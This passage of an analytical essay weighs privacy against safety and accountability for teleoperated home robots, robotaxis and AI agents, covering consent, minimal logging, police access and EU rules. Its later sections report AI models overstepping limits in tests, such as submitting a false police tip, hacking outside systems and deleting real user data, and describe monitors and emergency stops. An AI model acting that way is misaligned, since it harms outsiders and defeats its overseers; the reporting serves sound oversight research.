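Sometimes a robot's owner does not live with it. A son might buy one for his elderly mother and approve remote sessions from his phone, but the operator would be looking at her home. Rule 15 mentions users as well as keepers, and here the mother, as the user, should decide. If she has dementia and cannot decide, the son would have to judge what she would have wanted, which may differ from what reassures him.

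### From laundry to training data

Someone who asks for help with the laundry has not obviously agreed to help improve a company's product. The two purposes are easy to separate, since an operator can fold a shirt without anyone keeping the video. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a poll that asked the site's WhatsApp followers how they felt about NEO learning from data collected in their homes. Of the 870 people who answered, 48 were happy with it, 340 called it awful and a total breach of privacy, and 409 were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome. These were volunteers answering a casual question about a product few had seen, so the exact proportions mean little, but many people evidently want the help and have doubts about the training.

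BGR reports that NEO's owners can opt out of some data collection and sharing. Tau offers no such choice, but it tells customers about the training before they book. They have therefore agreed to it, at least formally, but withdrawing that agreement is a problem.

| When a Tau customer has second thoughts | What they can do | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | Cancel, or put rooms and objects off limits | Nothing yet |
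| During the visit | Stop it | The video so far and, unless Tau chooses to refund it, the fee |
| After the visit, before training | Ask Tau to delete the video | The service record, which Tau keeps for seven years |
| After training | Ask Tau to delete the video and not use it again | The service record, and whatever the model has learned |

The last row matters less than it may seem, because a model that has learned to wipe counters from thousands of visits probably reveals very little about any one kitchen. The stored video is a much greater threat to privacy, and Tau keeps it indefinitely unless the customer asks Tau to delete it. A company that took revocation seriously would delete the video after a fixed period and ask the customer again if it wanted to keep it longer.

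When the police request data, the owner's wishes may not count. The Gadgeteer reports that Tau promises not to sell or share customers' data, but no company can promise to ignore a valid warrant. A customer who agreed to have the floor mopped can hardly be said to have agreed to help detectives find out who was in the flat on a particular afternoon. If the police are entitled to the video, it is because they have met the legal test for taking it. Customers' only reliable protection is for the company to delete video before the police request it, or not to record it at all.

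### Showing the operator less

A company can reduce its dependence on consent by giving the operator a less detailed view. An operator who sees less learns less about the household, but may also do the job worse. Butler, Huang, Roesner and Cakmak studied this in *The Privacy-Utility Tradeoff for Remotely Teleoperated Robots* (2015). They surveyed people about their privacy concerns and about different visual filters, then had participants operate a robot through filtered video to see how well they could still carry out a task.

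People wanted protection from remote operators and preferred some filters to others. The researchers found that certain filters made the picture more private but left it good enough for the task. This undermines the claim that an operator must see everything to help. But the researchers measured privacy by people's opinions of the filters, which does not establish how much a curious operator could have worked out from the filtered picture, for example by recognising a neighbour from their build and clothes.

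Later products have complicated the choice of filter. Blurring faces, as 1X proposes, would protect guests who never consented, but it would leave Goldberg's bills and receipts readable. Filtering the operator's view also gives little protection if the company stores the original, and Tau has a commercial reason to store it because it treats the footage as training data. Companies now have to consider whether their software could learn from less detail, as well as whether the operator could manage with it, which was the main question in 2015.

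The detail an operator needs depends on the chore. An operator could steer a vacuum cleaner around a sofa by rough shapes, but would have to read the labels to sort medicines. A sensible default would be blurred video that the owner can sharpen for a particular task. The company would have to check that blurring does not cause more accidents, since Tau's robot knocked things over even with unblurred video.

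### Does consent replace the proportionality test?

Those who think valid consent is enough can point out that the proportionality test developed to restrain authorities that impose measures on people, whereas nobody imposes NEO on its owner. On their view, an adult living alone who would rather have a stranger fold the laundry than do it is the best judge of whether the help is worth the loss of privacy. Self-determination includes the right to make choices others find foolish, and an expert who overruled this one because its harms exceeded its benefits would be replacing the owner's privacy preferences with their own.

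This argument is convincing about the owner's own privacy, provided that the owner was well informed and could have refused. But it does not allow the company to intrude as much as it likes. A patient's consent to an operation permits the surgeon to cut, but not to make a longer incision than the operation needs, because the patient agreed on that understanding. People who let an operator into their home presumably do so on a similar understanding, so the necessity test still applies even when the owner has waived the balancing test.

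A person's consent also does not reduce the harm to anyone else. Suppose that an hour of remote help does 6 units of good, and that the live view does 5 units of harm to the owner and 2 to a guest. The session is disproportionate because the total harm is 7 units. If the owner gives valid consent, and this removes their 5 units from the calculation, the good clearly outweighs the remaining 2 units of harm. Now suppose that keeping the video would add 1 unit of good but 3 units of harm to the guest. The recording would not be worth the extra harm, and the owner's consent could not change that, because all of the extra harm falls on the guest.

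Consent therefore makes the proportionality test easier to meet but does not replace it. It makes the most difference when an adult lives alone and approves each session, and much less in a house full of children and visitors. European data protection law takes a similar approach, because consent gives a company a legal ground for using personal data but does not lift the limits on what it may collect. A regulator deciding whether someone consented freely must also consider whether the company made its service conditional on data that the service did not require. If Tau expanded to Berlin, it would have to explain why it needs to keep the video to clean a kitchen.

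## How much must be recorded to hold someone accountable

If Tau's robot breaks something in a customer's kitchen, the company may have to explain how it happened. That is a better reason to keep video of the kitchen than training its models. Accountability is a strong argument for keeping records, but a company could use it to justify keeping almost anything. How much it needs to keep depends on what an investigator or an injured person would have to find out.

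### What an investigator needs to know

When an autonomous system harms someone, an investigator will usually want answers to the five questions in this table. Most of the answers reveal little about the people the system was serving.

| Question | Record that answers it | Personal content |
|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | The machine's identifier and software version | None |
| On whose behalf? | An account number that the company can match to a name | The user's identity, but nothing they said or did |
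| Who was in control at that moment? | The time of each change of control | A staff or official identity number |
| What information did the system act on? | Sensor readings, messages or documents | Often a great deal |
| Who intervened? | The command, its author, its time and the reason given | The identity of whoever gave or requested the command |

A few lines of text would clear up some of the uncertainty about the San Mateo stop. The type and source of the first alarm would show how Waymo noticed the boys, the record of the stop command would show who ordered it and at whose request, and the door status would show whether the boys could get out. An investigator would need the cabin video only to judge whether the person watching should have recognised the gun as a toy.

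AI agents are harder to trace, because one agent may pass part of a task to another, which then uses a third company's software. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an "attribution gap", in which an action has valid credentials but nobody can connect it to a task that a person authorised. They cite a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. Such cases mainly lack a link between records. If every agent in the chain passed on the same task number, investigators could trace many more actions without anyone storing more of the user's correspondence.

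Even a complete record is not enough to hold someone accountable. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that someone must also be able to question the responsible party, judge the answer and require a correction. Its survey of 63 public papers and documents on agents found clear descriptions of activity records in 37, but a clear way to challenge an action in only one. One person did most of the classification, and companies may have procedures they do not publish. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that developers have described recording much more thoroughly than redress.

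### The German rule on handovers

Rule 16 of the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving requires a stored record of who was responsible for control, especially for handovers between a person and the car. The commission also wanted an international standard for handovers and their records, because cars cross borders.

It was writing mainly about a driver and a car, but a driverless fleet has more parties. A hypothetical record of one robotaxi trip might look like this:

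| Time | In control | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Car's software | Trip begins |
| 14:15:04 | Supervisor 12 | Smoke alarm; supervisor orders a stop |
| 14:21:40 | Fire officer 8 | Officer uses the manual override to move the car |
| 14:23:15 | Car's software | Officer returns control |

If the car hit a bollard at 14:22, this record would show whom to question first. It contains no pictures, conversations or passenger names. It would not show whether there was smoke, but a sensor reading could help determine that. Remote assistance needs a separate entry because an assistant who gives bad advice may share responsibility, even though the software keeps control.

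Rule 11 gives companies a further reason to collect data, since it requires manufacturers or operators to keep observing their systems after delivery and to improve them where reasonable. The rule is about observing the system, so fault reports, braking data and records of handovers would often be enough, though a company could misread it as permission to film passengers indefinitely.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

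*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to find out who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them. Each can be more or less intrusive.

| Measure | Milder form | More intrusive form |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A label showing that some AI agent is involved | A unique number linked to the user, the agent's goals and the tools it can use |
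| Real-time monitoring | Software checks actions against clear rules and stores nothing | Software combines the activity of many agents and alerts the authorities |
| Activity log | Summaries of significant actions | Every input and output, kept long after the agent has finished |

An identifier works somewhat like a number plate. A bank that receives a payment request could use the identifier to see that the request came from an agent, and refuse it if the agent did not meet the bank's security standards. The bank does not need to know why the user wants to make the payment. After a fraud, a regulator could use the identifier to ask the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

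Real-time monitoring does not require storage. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes a harmful message without keeping the chat. Some cloud companies already offer business customers a service without logs, although Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. But without stored records, software must recognise a problem immediately. It could stop an agent from exceeding a spending limit, but it would probably miss the agent that forwarded confidential manuscripts through messages that each looked reasonable.

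Chan and colleagues give the example of a hiring agent whose bias becomes apparent only after years of decisions at many companies. The main argument for keeping a log is that it would reveal such a pattern. Investigators might need an agent's records long after it stopped running.

People give up more privacy as they delegate more to agents. The company running an agent sees everything it does in one place, so agents may be easier to watch than people doing the same things themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could abuse this power. They also consider having the companies that supply computing power oversee agents that people run themselves. This would fill a gap in oversight, but it would also let more large companies see what their customers do.

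Chan and colleagues suggest collecting less information about low-risk activities and limiting access by granularity and quantity. Granularity is how much detail someone can see, from totals to named records, and quantity is how many records they can see. A regulator might receive monthly totals for all agents that make payments, but have to show a compelling need to see one user's record. Users could also appoint a trust to decide who may use their data. Chan and colleagues present these measures as options that need more research, and do not call for governments to introduce them immediately.

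### Why more logging is not always better

The case for recording everything is that nobody knows in advance which detail will explain an accident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, say that investigators need technical context, such as an agent's actions and changes to its permissions, and organisational context, including design changes, safeguards and approvals. This supports keeping thorough records, but much of that material concerns the company rather than its passengers. A record of why the operator relaxed an alarm is more important than a store of every passenger's conversations.

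The records that make an agent accountable can themselves become surveillance. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) calls this the traceability paradox, which 30 experts discussed at a workshop in Valencia in March 2026. For instance, a medical agent that could make a catastrophic error needs an audit trail, but the trail may contain intimate details about patients. Someone could also reuse the records of an agent that guards a home to watch the people living there.

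*When Agents Act Unwatched* rejects keeping everything, because detailed logs can expose workers' actions and private records to developers and auditors who don't need them. Surapani and colleagues point out that a complete log also attracts thieves. Even with extra logging, it is still necessary to listen to people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

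### Ways to record less and reveal less

Jenkins and colleagues list several techniques that could preserve evidence while exposing less personal information. They call these techniques promising directions for research, but each has weaknesses that the others only partly make up for.

Layered logs separate the basic facts of an action from its content. An outer layer might contain the time, the command and an action number, while an inner layer holds the video or messages. Investigators open the inner layer only if the outer one does not answer their question. This protects most people from casual inspection, but the outer layer can also be revealing. For example, an entry showing that an agent wrote to a cancer clinic discloses a lot even if nobody reads the message.

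Removing names does not solve this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information even after an organisation aggregates data or pseudonymises it by replacing names with codes. Suppose a city has 100,000 robotaxi rides a day, spread evenly over 500 starting streets and 96 quarter-hours. Someone with access to the log who saw a neighbour get into a car would find about two matching rides. If each passenger keeps the same code, seeing the neighbour leave on another day would usually be enough to identify their code and look up all their other rides. Using a new code for each ride would prevent this, but the first sighting would still narrow the neighbour's destination that day to about two places. People on quiet streets would be easier to identify than these averages suggest.

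**Selective disclosure** lets someone reveal part of a record and prove that it is genuine without showing the rest. A passenger could prove to an insurer that a supervisor was controlling the car at the time of a crash without disclosing the destination. But whoever chooses the extract can leave out inconvenient facts. A company might disclose the supervisor's stop command but not the warning it had ignored a minute earlier. An independent adjudicator should therefore be able to see which fields exist and order the company to reveal more.

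**Tamper-evident records** make later changes detectable. One common method gives each record a short digital fingerprint that also depends on the fingerprint before it:

*fₙ = H(fₙ₋₁, rₙ)*

Here *rₙ* is the new record, *fₙ₋₁* is the previous fingerprint, and *H* is a function that produces a different result if either input changes. Altering the third record therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one. A company that holds the whole chain could alter a record and recalculate the fingerprints, so someone outside the company must keep a copy of the latest one.

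This protects a record after someone has written it, but cannot show that the record was true or that the company recorded everything it should have. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues explain that a digital signature can prove that someone used a particular key, but not that the person understood and intended what followed. For example, a user who signs the instruction "arrange my trip" has not necessarily agreed to a non-refundable ticket.

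Removing a record breaks a tamper-evident chain, but a company can still delete video if it stores the video separately and puts only the video's fingerprint in the chain. For short content such as a name, it should add a secret random number before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number with the name. Otherwise, someone could try a list of names until one matched the fingerprint.

**Role-based access** gives people different views of the same event. A developer may need the full sequence of an agent's actions, while an outsider affected by one of them needs to know what happened, who was responsible and how to get it corrected. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends tying all these views to one action identifier, so that later explanations stay linked to the original event. But the company usually decides who has which role, and it may define "support staff" very broadly. Access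 rules also don't protect records from a valid warrant.

Deleting recordings soon after they are made, but preserving those of incidents, limits how much data others can steal or demand. Suppose 3,000 robotaxis each make 20 trips a day, and one trip in 10,000 leads to a dispute that video would help to settle. Over a year, the company would film 21.9 million trips but need video of only about 2,190. If people report 90% of disputes within a week, the company could delete ordinary video after a week and still preserve it for 1,971 of the disputed trips. It would then hold video of about 420,000 ordinary trips at a time, compared with 21.9 million if it kept everything for a year.

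The drawback of this policy is the other 219 disputes, some of which could be serious. It also fails if the company alone decides what counts as an incident. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", for example, covers harm that has occurred but not near misses. A better rule would preserve the relevant few minutes after any crash, override or complaint, and let passengers and bystanders ask for preservation without first proving wrongdoing.

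### What PegasusAI Studio keeps

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where AI agents help researchers build and run large computations on shared machines. The organisation operating those machines has to know who used them, but it does not necessarily have to read what researchers tell their agents.

| Record | When Studio keeps it |
|---|---|
| Usage per user, such as the number of messages, the model used and the length of each tool call | Always |
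| What happened after a failed run, including whether the user asked the agent for help and whether a new run succeeded | Always |
| Ratings of the agent's replies | When the user gives one |
| Text of the conversation and details of the agent's commands | Only if the user agrees |

Studio asks users whether it may collect their conversation text, with no answer preselected, and they can change their choice later. If the software cannot read the setting, it assumes the user has refused. The setting is also sent with the data, so the central collector can remove the text even if a user's session is still running on an old setting.

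Suppose an agent submits a computation that wastes a week of a laboratory's computing time, and its user has not agreed to share conversations. The operator could still find out whose account submitted the job, when it ran and how it failed. Agents work under the user's identity, cannot exceed that person's permissions and, by default, must ask before submitting any computation. The operator could therefore hold the user responsible for the computing time without reading the conversation.

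It would be harder to find out whether the user gave a bad instruction or the agent misunderstood a good one. When an agent works under the user's identity, the scheduler's audit trail also shows the agent's jobs as submitted by the user. The trail then shows who must answer for a job, but not which system acted. Adding an agent identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues describe would distinguish the agent's jobs from the user's without exposing the conversation. A user who wanted to blame the agent could then choose to disclose the relevant messages.

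The records that Studio always keeps identify individual users. Administrators can see each person's usage and failed runs, which a head of department might be tempted to use to judge competence. Thareja and colleagues show in case studies that the system works, but they had not yet collected user feedback on whether the agent's suggestions fixed failed runs. Studio is therefore good evidence that a service can operate without storing everyone's conversations, but much weaker evidence of how well its records would resolve a dispute.

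### When the police want the records

Records that a company keeps to explain its own conduct can also help the police investigate someone else. In the Los Angeles hit-and-run that Neuman recalls, a human driver struck a pedestrian near a Waymo car. The police published the car's video on YouTube, still marked as confidential commercial information, and asked the public to help identify the driver, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. Serve Robotics, which delivers for Uber Eats, gave the same police force video from at least one of its delivery robots for a criminal case, as 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* reported.

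Finding a hit-and-run driver is a good use of a short clip. The wider concern is how often police request and obtain robotaxi video, which published figures do not show. Neuman reports that Google received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed something in more than 80% of cases. But these figures cover all of Google's services worldwide, including Waymo, which has the same parent company, and most of the requests could concern email accounts. Waymo could provide the missing information by publishing separate figures for cabin and street footage.

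Waymo also faces the complaint that it discloses too little. Most hit-and-runs involving its cars around Phoenix go unsolved, and officers have repeatedly requested video that never arrived, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026). Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order before releasing footage. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company reviews the scope of each request, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process* (2026).

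Outside emergencies, requiring a court order is a sensible safeguard, even if it slows some investigations. The company should still preserve the relevant footage as soon as the police ask, so that it isn't deleted while they apply for the order. This matters especially when one of the company's own cars was in the collision, because the video may be evidence about the company too.

### Should AI companies have to report their users?

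Some proposals would go further and require AI companies to look for dangerous users and report them. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) focuses on people who might use AI to create a deadly pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. A company can ban such a person, but they can move to a competitor that knows nothing about them. Central reporting would let companies warn each other.

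One possible model is the American law on child sexual abuse material, which requires online services to report such material if they find it but does not require them to search for it. This distinction matters because a company that searches only because the law forces it to may count as the government's agent under the Fourth Amendment. Appeals courts have upheld the law because, as one put it, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

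A company can avoid a reporting duty by not looking at conversations, or by encrypting them or running its model on the user's own device so that it never sees them. De Mello Barreto therefore considers a second legal model, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes banks keep certain records and report transactions above a set amount. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, partly because it covered specific kinds of transaction and did not give the government direct access without legal process.

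Supporters of a similar law for AI could rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. But courts have since made exceptions for digital data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned mobile phone location records, the Supreme Court considered how revealing the data was, how much it covered, and whether its collection was inescapable and automatic.

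Conversations with an AI system can reveal more than a list of locations, and very many people use these systems. De Mello Barreto thinks users' weakest argument is currently that their records are collected automatically, because they choose what to type. That argument is stronger for AI agents, which can read an inbox and generate records while the user is asleep. Blanket record-keeping for agents would therefore be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than the bank law was, though courts have not settled how far *Carpenter* extends.

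De Mello Barreto suggests safeguards such as scanning only for specific signs of catastrophic misuse, deleting data after a fixed period and barring the police from using it for other crimes. Independent boards could check that the scanning did not expand, and people could sue if someone misused their data. Even narrow scanning would make mistakes. If companies scanned 100 million conversations a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, they would flag 1,000 innocent conversations every day. A person should review each flagged conversation before a company sends it to the authorities.

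Requiring companies to report what their systems do is easier to justify. Under California's SB 53, developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Sidhu and colleagues. These incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. A company can often describe such behaviour without identifying any user.

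### What the EU requires

In Europe, the main logging duty is in *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, which requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it is operating, but they don't have to include every input the system receives.

Its most detailed rules apply to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The minimum therefore excludes the faces of people who did not match. These rules are a good example of how to limit personal content while still recording who made the decision.

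Providers must keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Organisations that use the systems have a similar six-month minimum, according to appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*. Providers must also report serious incidents within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases (Sidhu and colleagues).

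The Act's logging duties and its rules on human oversight have both been postponed to December 2027 for listed high-risk fields and August 2028 for certain regulated products. The law that delayed them took effect only six days before the original deadline of 2 August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Nannini and colleagues note that the draft technical standard on human oversight also covers logging.

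Even once the duties apply, there may be no single company responsible for the full set of logs. An agent that screens job applicants might combine one company's model with another's software and a third's database, with each company keeping only its own logs. A rejected applicant seeking an explanation might have to find and question all three. Requiring the employer to keep a common number for each action, and to collect the relevant records after a complaint, would put that burden on the organisation that chose the system.

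### Overrides need records too

A supervisor who stops a robotaxi or takes over a home robot exercises power over the people inside or nearby. If the company records only what the machine did, nobody can properly question the supervisor's decision. A useful record of an override would include:

- the command, and when it began and ended;
- who gave it, and anyone who requested it;
- the reason they gave at the time;
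- a reference to the alarm or video they relied on;
- what the company told the people affected.

Software can fill in most of this automatically. The supervisor should add the reason as soon as the danger has passed, before anyone has time to make up a more favorable one. In the Poole case, written reasons made it much easier for the tribunal to see what the council had overlooked. The last item would have preserved the false explanation given to the San Mateo boys, and someone at Waymo or the police would have had to answer for it.

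Companies should also record important decisions not to intervene. Otherwise, reviewers would have evidence to criticise a supervisor who stops a car, but not one who dismisses a genuine alarm. Companies should record the police requests they refuse for the same reason.

Who should hold the records is less obvious. The company needs them to fix faults, but it has an incentive to discard any that embarrass it. The police would be a poor choice because they sometimes request the overrides. A regulator is more independent, but if it collected every company's video, its database would tempt thieves and other agencies.

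The German commission suggested that an independent public agency study accidents involving automated vehicles, and that a neutral body collect difficult traffic situations to help develop safety standards. The commission mainly wanted to learn from failures, but a similar body could protect evidence. The company would keep the video for a short time and send the neutral body a digital fingerprint of the video, along with a brief record of the override. The body would not need passengers' names, and it could order the company to preserve the video if someone complained.

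This would cost more than leaving everything with the company, and the neutral body would depend on the company to report each override. After every override, passengers should receive a receipt with the action number, the reason and a way to complain. They could help check that the company had reported the override by comparing the receipt with the independent record. The car should show the receipt on its screen as well as sending it to the account holder, because the person who ordered the ride may not be the passenger.

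## How safety is weighed against privacy and agency

Records help people correct bad decisions, but nobody can take back a leaked secret or revive a patient killed by the wrong drug. Many people who work on AI safety therefore argue that companies should monitor autonomous systems more closely, and override them more readily, when the possible harm is more serious and harder to undo.

### Gravity and reversibility

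The gravity of a harm and its reversibility matter at different steps of the proportionality test. Gravity affects the balancing step, because preventing a greater harm can outweigh a greater intrusion. Reversibility mainly affects the necessity step. If an agent files an email in the wrong folder, its user can move it back, so a weekly review works about as well as live monitoring and intrudes less. But a weekly review would come too late if the agent published the email.

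The table applies this to four tasks that an office agent might do.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor harm | Filing emails: the user reviews a sample each week | Sending routine replies: the software holds each one for two minutes |
| Grave harm | Changing staff passwords: live alerts and a stop command | Paying a large sum abroad: a person approves the payment first |

Sensitive information strengthens the case both for and against monitoring. An agent with access to medical records can do more harm than one that books meeting rooms, but whoever monitors it also sees more private information. Giving the agent access to fewer records is often better than watching it more closely.

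The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government institutes and universities. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles for managing their risks, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), interruptibility (being able to stop it) and human oversight. Together, these principles support making human intervention depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable. The contributors' agreement gives the practices some support but does not show that they all work, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some are much better established than others.

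Letting an agent earn freedom through a good record suits small, frequent tasks better than tasks that could cause a rare disaster. If an agent completes *n* similar, independent tasks without a serious error, its true error rate is probably below about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). An agent that has placed 3,000 grocery orders without a serious error probably has an error rate below 1 in 1,000, which may be good enough for groceries. To show that an agent makes a fatal mistake less than once in a million actions, it would have to complete about three million actions without one.

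A record of reliability also applies only to the version of the model that produced it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, simulated a situation in which one of them had attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Another update could instead make an agent worse, so an agent should have to requalify for at least its riskiest permissions after each update.

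### What agents did in their developers' tests

The best recent evidence for close monitoring comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms and obtained restricted data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal impact.

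In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. The model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description", although the site gave no description of the perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam and did not forward it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police first heard about the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police criticised the company for taking two months to detect and report it, though 81 days had passed.

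The tip did little harm, but only because a spam filter caught it. If it had reached detectives, they might have wasted time on it or questioned an innocent person.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

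Anthropic found four further incidents in which models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. Another mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

These cybersecurity tests are weak evidence of how everyday agents behave, because the testers removed the usual safeguards and asked the models to attack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, although it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The police tip did much less harm but is more relevant to daily use, because the model acted without such a request.

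Close monitoring would probably have helped. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour, but one set of after-the-fact monitors would have missed the most worrying case. Anthropic already knew what had gone wrong when it ran these tests, so the monitors may do less well against a new kind of failure.

### When an emergency stop comes too late

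In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and public release. For research, OpenAI has built a central system that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to its *Control Room*.

凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes an AI monitor that checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, the monitor raises an alert or sends the job's number to Control Room to stop the job. The software then blocks the job's next request to run the model. This can take up to 35 seconds because earlier permissions are stored temporarily, and OpenAI aims to make the stop immediate.

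The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) lists an alert that did not lead to the expected stop among OpenAI's reasons for revising its procedures.

A stop prevents a harm only if

*d + s < h*

where *d* is the time from the agent's first wrong step to the decision to stop, *s* is the time the stop takes, and *h* is the time from the first wrong step until the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose a monitor needs five minutes to recognise a problem and the stop takes 35 seconds. The stop would save most of a database that an agent needs an hour to delete, but none of one that it can delete in 10 seconds. A faster stop would make no difference in the second case, because nearly all of the delay comes before the decision.

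Developers need to set limits on fast or irreversible actions beforehand. One method is to check an action before it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic had forbidden the model that submitted the police tip to buy anything, open or sign in to accounts, give personal details or send anything destructive. But the company said the model's instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny. A list of prohibited actions covers only what its author thought of, while an agent restricted to a list of permitted actions will refuse harmless tasks that nobody listed. For actions that are hard to undo, it is usually better for the agent to refuse too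 much.

The wording of an instruction can also weaken a limit. Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell a model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. In the four incidents in which models broke into outside systems, the testers had wrongly said there was no access. A technical block is safer than either wording if someone checks that it works before each test.

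Another option is to delay the action. If an email program holds an agent's messages for two minutes, and a stop takes 35 seconds to take effect, a monitor has 85 seconds to notice a problem and decide whether to intervene. The delay makes an otherwise irreversible action reversible for a short time. It does little harm when the message is routine, but much more when it is an urgent warning.

Limits set beforehand often protect privacy better than monitoring, because nobody has to read anything to block a payment above a fixed sum. But they can reduce the user's self-determination by preventing the agent from making a large payment the user wants. The user should be able to make that payment personally or approve an exception.

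### Tests and daily use

Close monitoring of a developer's own tests exposes few outsiders. The people and companies in a sealed test's records are usually invented, so there is hardly any privacy to weigh against safety. The main burden is extra computing, which the developer pays for. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing at about 20% for OpenAI during development. A mistaken stop wastes some of the developer's working time but doesn't disrupt any customer's journey or payment.

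Problems are also easier to recognise in a sealed test. OpenAI trains its most advanced models offline and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The same alarm would be useless for an agent that books flights, because the agent has to use the internet.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mainly from its own research, tests and training. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) that the software flagged. It would be hard to object to this search on privacy grounds. A similar search of customers' transcripts would expose the letters, finances and illnesses of millions of people, and the software would flag so many transcripts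 that it would barely narrow the search.

Agents in daily use also mix parts of life that people normally keep separate, so a monitor checking an agent's invoices for fraud might also read the user's messages to a divorce lawyer. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act does not adequately address such privacy problems.

This leaves room for some monitoring of daily use. Anthropic says its released models already run with software that checks inputs and outputs in real time and blocks prohibited cyber activity. An automatic check for a few specific dangers is much less intrusive than a person reading conversations, especially if the company keeps no record when the check finds nothing.

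The distinction between tests and daily use is harder to apply to a developer's own staff. Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents. Monitoring staff is easier to justify than monitoring customers, because there are far fewer staff, they may be using models that the company has not yet judged safe to release, and an error could harm people outside the company. But employees cannot easily refuse, and an agent's records can show who works slowly, who is ill and who has complained about a manager. The company should therefore use the records to investigate the agent, not to rate employees or identify those who raise safety concerns.

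Tests that involve real websites are harder still to classify. When the model in Anthropic's test downloaded a real company's user data, the test's records could have included information about people who had never used Claude. Monitoring may protect these people from the agent, but it can also expose their data to whoever reviews the test. Calling something a test is therefore not enough to justify close monitoring, because the justification depends on whose information the records contain.

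The necessity test is a reason to run such evaluations offline where possible, which protects outsiders from both the agent and the reviewers. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic has switched off live access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. If a test needs a live website, the developer should get the owner's permission, monitor the test in real time, and delete any outsiders' data after notifying those affected and finishing its investigation.

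### A tiny chance of an enormous harm

If graver dangers justify greater intrusion, a large enough danger might seem to justify any intrusion. The rule for uncertain alarms multiplies the possible harm by its probability, so even a tiny chance of enormous harm would be enough to justify intrusion.

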